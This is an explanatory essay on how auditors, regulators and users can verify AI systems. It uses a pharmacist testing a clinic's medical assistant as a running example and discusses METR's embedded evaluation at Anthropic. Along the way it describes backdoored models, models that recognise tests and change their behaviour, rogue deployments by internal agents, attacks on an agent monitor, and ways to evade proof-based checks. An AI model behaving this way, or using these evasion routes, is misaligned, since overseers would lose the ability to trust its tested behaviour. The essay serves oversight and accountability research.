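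The pharmacist can learn a lot from queries alone. A single wrong dose without a warning disproves the claim that the assistant always gives a warning, and a few hundred questions give her a fair estimate of how often it fails on questions of that kind. But she can't try every question, so she has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods are unreliable at finding failures that usual tests miss, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

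*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit must at least include queries, because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system. That still seems right, since paperwork alone couldn't show the pharmacist how the assistant answers a question about a sick child. The paper also says the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That was reasonable for most systems in 2024, but it doesn't hold for models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

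So the case against relying on queries has become stronger since Casper and colleagues wrote, and auditors' access has also improved. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading private models could only query them and read limited documentation. By 2026 a few auditors had considerably more access, including METR when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report.

An auditor can learn more if the developer switches off the safeguards around a model. Many products combine a model with separate filters that check its inputs and outputs, and someone who can only ask questions can't tell which part produced an answer. Suppose the clinic's warnings come from a filter that adds "please check this dose" whenever a question mentions a child. With the filter off, the pharmacist would discover that the model itself never gives warnings and know to test it with questions about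 adults. If she could also see the model's probabilities, she might find that it had given 55% to one dose and 40% to another, then stated the first without a warning.

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues report that, on image systems, such searches are far more effective than blind trial and error. Text is harder because words can't change by small amounts, but several methods work there too. Some of the inputs these methods find look like gibberish. If gibberish makes the assistant state a wrong dose without a warning, the pharmacist knows that the assistant can fail, but not how often it will fail for a nurse. The auditor can also look for hidden problems by training the model further, since abilities that a developer trained it not to show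 can return after training on a few examples.

Training data and checkpoints can show where a behaviour came from. Šekrst could trace what OLMo said about itself only because its developers had published both. The pharmacist could check whether the company rewarded warnings for matching errors or merely for sounding responsible. She could also search the data for the questions in the company's test report. If the assistant was trained on them, its good score is little evidence of how well it would answer new ones. She would still have to test the finished assistant, because the data can't show how it behaves.

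Company records and staff are the only way to learn how many demonstrations the company tried, which results it left out and which version it sold to the clinic. Examining the model can't reveal these facts. An engineer might mention in an interview, for example, that the team stopped testing children's doses because the results were bad. But records may be incomplete, or nobody may have read them, as happened with Anthropic's records of the break-ins.

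Companies have a legitimate reason to limit this access, because a leak of the weights would give their product to competitors or criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. But these arrangements can also give the company control over what the auditor publishes, which is a problem for the clinic.

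### What an auditor takes on trust

An auditor rarely has every kind of access, so readers need to know what the auditor had to assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The higher the level, the more the auditor verifies instead of assuming.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
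|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
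| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, computer hardware and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

The levels describe how confident the auditor is in its findings, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

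At AAL-1, an auditor might report that she found no unflagged errors in three weeks of testing, but she couldn't rule out that the company had shown her its best version. At AAL-2, she would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which could reveal that it had published only its best results. A company determined to deceive her might still succeed by keeping a bad system out of the sample. At AAL-3, she could examine whatever she liked, and at AAL-4, she would assume that the company was trying to cheat.

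In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. When developers allowed more access, they usually did so under private contracts, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Auditors had already piloted AAL-1. AAL-2 still needed standard methods and better ways to protect company secrets, but Brundage and colleagues expected it to become possible by the middle of the year. METR's study that autumn had the extensive internal data one would expect at AAL-2, but it dealt with the pace of research at one company, which is much narrower than the company-wide audit Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

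Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, mainly because auditors can't yet prove that they have seen everything. Auditors could try to account for all of a company's computing power. If its chips did more work than its listed training runs required, there may be a model that nobody disclosed. But this accounting is technically hard, and a dishonest company could falsify the logs. AAL-4 would therefore also require hardware that produces proof of what it ran, and auditors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

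Even a rigorous audit can examine a different system from the one in use. Brundage and colleagues warn of *configuration drift*, in which a company changes a model's instructions, filters, information sources or tools after the audit without changing the model itself. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to expire when those conditions change. If the clinic's supplier built its assistant on a large developer's model, an audit of that developer would help, but it wouldn't cover the supplier's drug database or its instructions to the model.

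### Evidence from inside the model

Most of the evidence so far is what a model says or does. Training shapes this behavior, and a model may change it during a test. *Interpretability* research instead examines a model's internal activity to work out what the model represents and how it reaches its answers.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking for flattery, in this case whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. By querying the model, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't. White-box access also lets her train a *classifier*, a simple statistical program, to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally, and so can't tailor its answers to them.

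The pharmacist could do something similar with the assistant's errors. She could record its internal activity on 1,000 questions with known answers, train a classifier on half of them to recognise the wrong answers, and test it on the other half. If the classifier caught 90% of the wrong answers and the assistant had flagged only 50%, its internal activity would contain information about its errors that its warnings left out. The company could then improve the warnings.

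In 2024, Casper and colleagues called such methods imperfect and listed thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem. The best validation since then comes from experiments in which researchers planted a state in a model and so knew the right answer. In the experiments by Ferrara and by Rubin and colleagues, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified the planted state more reliably than the models' own accounts did.

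But a state that a researcher planted is easier to read than one that arose by itself. A classifier can also detect a state almost perfectly even if researchers have misnamed that state, as may have happened with Ferrara's "pain" pattern. Or a classifier can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what a model has learned. The one used by Rubin and colleagues did better than chance even on an untrained network. And a classifier that finds nothing may have missed information that the model stores in a form the classifier can't read.

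Another problem is that when errors are rare, most of the answers the classifier flags may be right. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, and the classifier flags 90% of those but also 10% of the right ones. Only 32% of the flagged answers would then be wrong (0.045/(0.045 + 0.095)). That may be good enough for deciding which doses a nurse should look up, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a model of concealing something.

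Interpretability can also help with models that can tell they are being tested. Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved more as it would in ordinary use. An auditor with access to the weights could repeat her test with the same kind of alteration. If the model then flagged fewer errors, she would have reason to distrust its original score, though she would also have to check that the alteration hadn't just made the model worse in general.

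For now, an auditor should treat interpretability as another source of evidence, with different weaknesses from the rest, and not as a direct view of what a model is thinking. It will remain useful only if developers don't train models to pass its tests. If the company rewarded the assistant for satisfying the pharmacist's classifier, the assistant might learn to produce the internal activity the classifier detects without giving better warnings. The pharmacist should therefore keep the classifier private, as she does her questions.

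### Is the clinic using the model that passed?

Testing a model doesn't justify trust in a service if the company serves a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly use a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the promised one, mix in the cheaper model's answers at random, or switch to the promised model whenever it detected test questions. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that no outsider can confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one people are using. She contrasts this with operating systems, where each component now normally has a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

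A user who sees only a model's answers can look for statistical differences between them and the answers of a reference copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this with questions that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't single them out. An honest provider's answers may differ a little from the reference, for example because of different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by first adjusting for differences that affect all the answers, then counting the answers that remain very unlikely under the reference model. It met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest services tested, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time. At that rate, a nurse who tried ten questions would have a 35% chance of getting no answers from the substitute.

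These tests cost very little, but they require a copy of the right model, which the clinic can download only if the developer has released the weights. For a closed model, an auditor with access to the tested version would have to run the comparison. Brundage and colleagues include such a check in AAL-2.

Stronger methods are available if the provider cooperates. With *TOPLOC*, the provider records small "fingerprints" of the model's internal calculations as the model writes, and someone else who has the model can check them with a fraction of the original computation. Some modern chips can also certify which software they are running, as FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* explains. The clinic would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the assistant's, which is an improvement if the chip's maker has nothing to gain from the sale.

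A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply, without requiring the person checking it to have a copy of the model or trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider can then produce a proof that it used those weights. If the pharmacist checked the replies in her test and the clinic checked its own replies against the same commitment, they would know that they were dealing with the same model.

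Anthropic tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model Meta had advertised with another version's score. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check and is about 19 megabytes. Producing proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computing as running the model normally. The team verified the protocol with a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, but doesn't promise that the working code matches the protocol exactly.

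Solberg (2026), who developed a competing system, describes important limits of FlashProve in *Sable*. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. A provider could also cut a reply short, perhaps just before a warning, and the shortened reply would still pass. The proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. On two sets of text, that version's preferred next token differed from the original's 6.8% and 9.4% of the time. The pharmacist would therefore have to test the whole-number version, since that is the version the proofs cover.

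Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the entire reply, including where it ends. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the reply, but the provider needn't prove everything. If the clinic asked for proof of one reply in a hundred, the proofs would take about half as long as generating all the replies. If the clinic chose which replies to check after they arrived, a provider that used a cheaper model for one reply in ten would have a 99.5% chance of failing at least one of the first 50 checks. But Sable's proofs gradually leak information about the weights, and after about 20,000 of them someone could reconstruct a closed model. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

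A proof of the model's identity also leaves out much of what makes an assistant good or bad. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models can't verify the hidden instructions a provider adds to their questions or how much reasoning it lets the model do. Song proposes a system for verifying individual replies without revealing either. Until something like that is in use, the company could tell the assistant to "avoid alarming users with unnecessary warnings", and the clinic would get fewer warnings from the same model that passed the test.

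## Can the public rely on outside evaluators?

Staff at a clinic in another town won't have watched the hospital pharmacist test the assistant. They will read her report, which is testimony, like the company's own, so they have to decide whether to believe her. In the earlier example, a pass from a trusted auditor raised a clinic's confidence in the assistant from 50% to 82%. Staff at the second clinic might think there is a 25% chance that this pharmacist would have written a favourable report whatever she found, because she is careless or has a friend at the company. In that case, a good assistant gets a favourable report 92.5% of the time and a bad assistant gets one 40% of the time, so the report raises their confidence only to 70%.

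### How a layperson can judge an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how people without expertise can decide which experts to believe. He thought they could use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, others' assessments of their expertise (including degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records.

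Goldman saw limits to judging experts by their arguments, their agreement with other experts, or their track records. A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, though she may notice that one expert answers objections and the other ignores them. Agreement adds nothing if the other experts would believe whatever the first one said, like a guru's followers. A track record helps only if the layperson can check the expert's past claims, which may have been as hard to judge as the current ones when they were made. Some claims do become easy to check later. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

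### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test case, because METR saw a great deal and the public can see little of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, or roughly half a year of work for one person. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

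METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything non-public from the published text. METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that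 faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a company's internal systems and staff, still has to judge what people say. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run to finish. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and METR could compare that opinion with the headcount data, which a journalist who heard the same remark could not have done.

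Two details affect how far to trust the result. Midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, but Anthropic presumably knew its own figures. The decision is awkward because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names the allocation of compute as something the public should be able to track, and says outside evaluators will monitor such figures. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

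### When most of the evidence is missing

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR published a table of what it had seen and couldn't describe. The table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

The more often a company redacts harmless material, the less suspicious a redaction should make a reader. Suppose a company would remove 95% of the unflattering evidence and 80% of the rest, because nearly all the evidence contains trade secrets. A redaction then raises the chance that the hidden evidence is unflattering from 50% to only 54%. If the company would remove just 20% of the rest, the chance rises to 83%. Anthropic's explanation makes the first case more plausible here, since measures of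 algorithmic progress are valuable to competitors whatever the results.

Readers can't easily tell which results Anthropic would have found unflattering. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. But it had set a warning threshold at a twofold speed-up and told the public in August that it was below that figure. So readers can't sensibly adjust METR's estimate up or down to allow for what is missing.

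The redactions do more damage by preventing readers from checking METR's judgment. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Honest reporting would have been enough if the evidence were one clear measurement, but here readers also need METR to have interpreted it well. Another competent team might have looked at the same data and settled on 1.5.

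Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued against relying on evaluators in this way about six weeks before METR's study came out. She thinks outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but that on difficult scientific judgments they should, as far as possible, be able to read the evidence and form their own views. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so in her view an evaluator can't simply verify a company's safety claims, which are too vague to check as an accountant might check a bank balance. She thinks evaluators should produce evidence that other people can argue about.

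She expects three benefits from publishing it. AI companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going faster, could help set standards. And outsiders could judge from the published methods which evaluators were careful and which were too friendly. This third benefit bears directly on Goldman's problem, because a layperson who couldn't follow the statistics could still see whether critics had found mistakes in METR's work and whether METR had answered them.

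Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. She gives METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example that comes close to her ideal. She worked on the investigation, and says a careful reader's interpretation of what it means is "about as good as mine". The same can't be said of the Anthropic study, although Cotra works at METR and was describing what its own investigations should aim for.

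### The case for keeping it confidential

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents embedded evaluators as a substitute for publishing. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and be independent, which means not owning shares in the company they evaluate.

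The argument about competitors is stronger than it first appears, because if the danger is that AI research is accelerating, publishing what makes it faster could make the danger worse. Security is also a concern. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but everyone who holds a company's secrets is another possible source of a leak.

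But this only justifies withholding material from the public, and Anthropic has also withheld it from a parliament. In November, the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked for METR's full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne asked for a copy in confidence by December 11 and pointed out that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that will read it privately.

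Byrne seems right about that. Sharing industrial secrets with a committee of politicians may be risky, but its members could send a technical adviser to read the report in a secure room. A second evaluator could also read it. It would see the same data as METR, so it couldn't discover that Anthropic had left something out, but it could say whether it would have drawn the same conclusion.

### Redactions that didn't matter

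METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published earlier in the year, was much more reassuring about redactions. It covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between February 16 and March 16, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report without needing their approval.

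METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them very hard to shut down. The report stated at the top that, except where the text said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

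That statement requires less trust than the November one, because readers can see most of what METR relied on. It still depends on METR's opinion of what was important. METR says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had a fairly high bar for objecting. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

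The pilot also let any company leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell from the report whether another company joined and then left. METR had to keep all the participants willing to continue. It says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The November study makes the spring statement more believable. If METR declared the redactions unimportant every time, the declaration would be no evidence that they were. METR has now shown that it will report when a company removes most of the best evidence, even a company it depends on for access.

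### Agreement, credentials and track record

Goldman's other kinds of evidence give a mixed picture of METR. White writes in the letter that Anthropic broadly agrees with the November conclusions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own. This agreement gives METR some support, because Anthropic saw the hidden evidence and had published a more cautious sentence in August. News reports such as the one from Scripps News add no further support, because the journalists got the figure from METR.

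Credentials help the public less with evaluators than with a pharmacist, who could lose her licence. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Those organisations employ people who can recognise good technical work, so their choice of METR is some evidence that it is competent. It is weaker evidence that METR is tough, since a company might also choose an evaluator because it is pleasant to deal with. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but the public can't repeat a test on data it has never seen.

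METR's best track record is in finding security flaws. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems. Findings like these are the easiest to check, because OpenAI's engineers could try each attack and see whether it worked.

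METR's judgments about catastrophe are much harder to score. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly risk of catastrophe from a model at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe is 1.1 times as likely if the first is right (0.99/0.90), so someone who started out 50% confident in the first evaluator's estimate would end the year 52% confident. Showing which evaluator was better calibrated would take decades without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed many times by then.

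METR's willingness to criticise is easier to observe. METR (2026) said in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in November that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have said either.

### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the essayist SE Gyges (2026) answers no. The essay responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies embed evaluators such as METR. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

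SE Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. METR also has financial ties to the industry. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of the models they sell. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the organisation from which METR emerged. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. By SE Gyges's account, METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving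 had funded.

The essay's other objections are that METR has only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

METR could probably survive the loss of free model use, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The social ties are a harder problem, because they can influence even someone who means to be fair, and disclosing them doesn't remove them. METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties, but we can't tell whether it would have been harsher without them, particularly since it admits that the need for good relations affected some of its decisions in the four-company pilot. It has also said that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

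METR's small team produced a useful estimate of one quantity in eleven weeks, but checking everything a company does would take more people. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools. Reading the 141,000 test records that Anthropic searched for break-ins would take those six people 235 working days if each read 100 a day. AI could read the records much faster, but then the evaluators would have to trust the AI. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

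The essay is right about the terms of METR's authority. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, so the company can't stop METR from calling something dangerous but may stop it from explaining why. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed after announcing it so publicly. That gives METR some protection, but no power to see records that Anthropic wants to withhold.

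### What auditors and bank examiners can do

Accountants and bank examiners have similar conflicts of interest, and the law deals with them in different ways.

| | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | If the company refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a US listed company | A committee of independent directors | The company | The auditor can withhold its opinion, which the company needs for its annual accounts |
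| Supervision of a US national bank | The government | The bank, at rates the government sets | The government can compel access and penalise the bank |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | METR can object or leave |

METR comes out better on payment in the table than in SE Gyges's account. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and this has gone badly wrong. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other work auditors could do for companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must also tell investors within days and say whether the two had disagreed. An AI company could easily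 promise to do the same when it drops an outside evaluator, so that the public would know.

Bank examiners can demand any record and question the bank's officers under oath, which are the powers METR most lacks. Their findings are usually confidential, so here too the public has to rely on people who have seen evidence it can't see. That is tolerable because the examiners answer to the government and can order a bank to change. But after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified serious problems and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

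METR's staff may see as much as a bank examiner does, so Amodei's comparison is reasonable about access. It is misleading about power, because all they can do about what they see is publish what Anthropic lets them.

### What companies have to allow

In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own tests. Developers are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself gives the European Commission the powers that come closest to a bank examiner's. The Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do the work, demand access, and fine a developer that refuses.

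California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to say how far they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to use any, so a company can comply by saying that it used none. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the original text for five years. A regulator or court might later be able to check whether the justification was honest.

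Voluntary pledges require less. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta didn't sign.

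In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of the UK Commons science committee asked the minister for AI whether pledges are enough, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants METR's full report, planned to ask AI companies whether testing before release should be compulsory, according to *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

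These rules and pledges mostly apply to the companies that develop the largest models. A small company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model may not be covered, although laws on medical devices might apply. If the clinic wants the pharmacist to see the company's test records and publish what she finds, it will probably have to require that in the purchase contract.

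## What can users check for themselves, and how well do they judge?

Most people who use an AI assistant will never read an audit of it. They decide for themselves whether to believe its answers, as they do with other things they read online. The philosopher Magnus lists five strategies people use to judge online claims and argues that none works well on chatbots.

### Five ways to judge a claim

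People often believe a claim because it comes from an authority, such as a medical journal. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only how people write, not the world they write about. He compares it to a chess program trained on everything people have written about chess, which might play well for a while and then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Since he finished the paper in 2024, AI systems have proved mathematical results that are hard to reconcile with this view. But his practical worry still applies, because a system that can prove a theorem may still get the dose of a child's medicine wrong.

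Style is another clue, but a less reliable one with chatbots than with people. People usually pick up the language of physics while learning physics, so someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some. Chatbots can write like physicists even when the physics is wrong. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, add that a smooth conversation can lead users to trust a chatbot as they would a person. When one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, it answered 1802, about three hundred years too late. Newer models make fewer mistakes like this, but write them just as fluently.

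Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible, but Magnus thinks this works only for rejecting claims. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone could see from the name that this was wrong. But he thinks plausibility isn't a reason to accept a chatbot's claim, because the chatbot doesn't separate guesses from assertions. The clinic's assistant is supposed to separate the two by flagging its unreliable answers, so whether his objection applies to it depends on how well the warnings match the errors.

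A reader who knows part of a subject can test a source on that part and then trust it on the rest. This is sensible with a textbook, because it would be a coincidence if the book became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. But ChatGPT explained a well-known argument related to the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis quite well, then got the thesis itself wrong.

A user can also consult several sources. Magnus says that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway may not need the chatbot. But the assistant can still save the clinic time, because checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. A doctor might need half an hour to work out which of a patient's nine drugs is causing a rash, but only two minutes to look up the one the assistant suggests.

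### Assistants that search and cite

The version of ChatGPT that Magnus tested answered from memory. Many current assistants search the web and link to what they find, so a user can rely on the linked page's authority instead of the chatbot's. This works only if the page exists and supports the claim, and the user reads it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, therefore want users to have more than citations. Users should be able to see which evidence supports which claim, find out why the system chose that evidence, and challenge the answer.

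Chatbots have often mentioned evidence without supplying it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges, none later than October 2025, in which a user replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation that could be checked. The chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority 31.9% of the time, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small check, and some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. In 28.7% of the exchanges, the user's next message asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The records don't show how many people opened a link or looked elsewhere.

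In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that linked to its sources, and used a browser extension to track their browsing. The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

Links can mislead users who don't open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. It also reports that AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources than traditional search did.

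Yazan and colleagues found that participants who opened more AI pages were more accurate overall, which gives some support for asking a second AI. But the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right, not when it had been wrong, as Magnus would expect if chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Visiting ordinary websites didn't clearly help either. However, the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so looking up a dose in a reference book should work better.

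### Spot-checking

Magnus doubts that an overall accuracy rate for chatbots would mean much, because the rate would depend on the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. The clinic can avoid most of this problem by measuring the rate on its own questions. Staff can *spot-check* the assistant by picking some of its answers at random and looking each one up.

Suppose the clinic checks 60 answers and finds no errors. If 5% of the assistant's answers were wrong, the chance of picking 60 right ones would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. When the checks find no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 1% would take 300 error-free checks. If one of the 60 answers is wrong, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

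The clinic is most worried about errors in answers that carry no warning, so staff should pick answers to check at random from that group. They should not choose answers because they look odd or are easy to look up.

Sixty checks without an error can be much stronger evidence than anything the company supplied. Suppose a good assistant gets 1% of its unflagged answers wrong and a bad one gets 10% wrong. Sixty correct answers in a row are then about 300 times as likely from the good assistant as from the bad one, which raises the clinic's confidence that the assistant is good from 50% to 99.7%. But if the bad assistant gets only 3% of its unflagged answers wrong, the result is only 3.4 times as likely from the good one, and confidence rises to 77%.

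An error rate just under 5% might also be too high. If nurses act on 1,000 unflagged answers a month, nearly 50 could be wrong.

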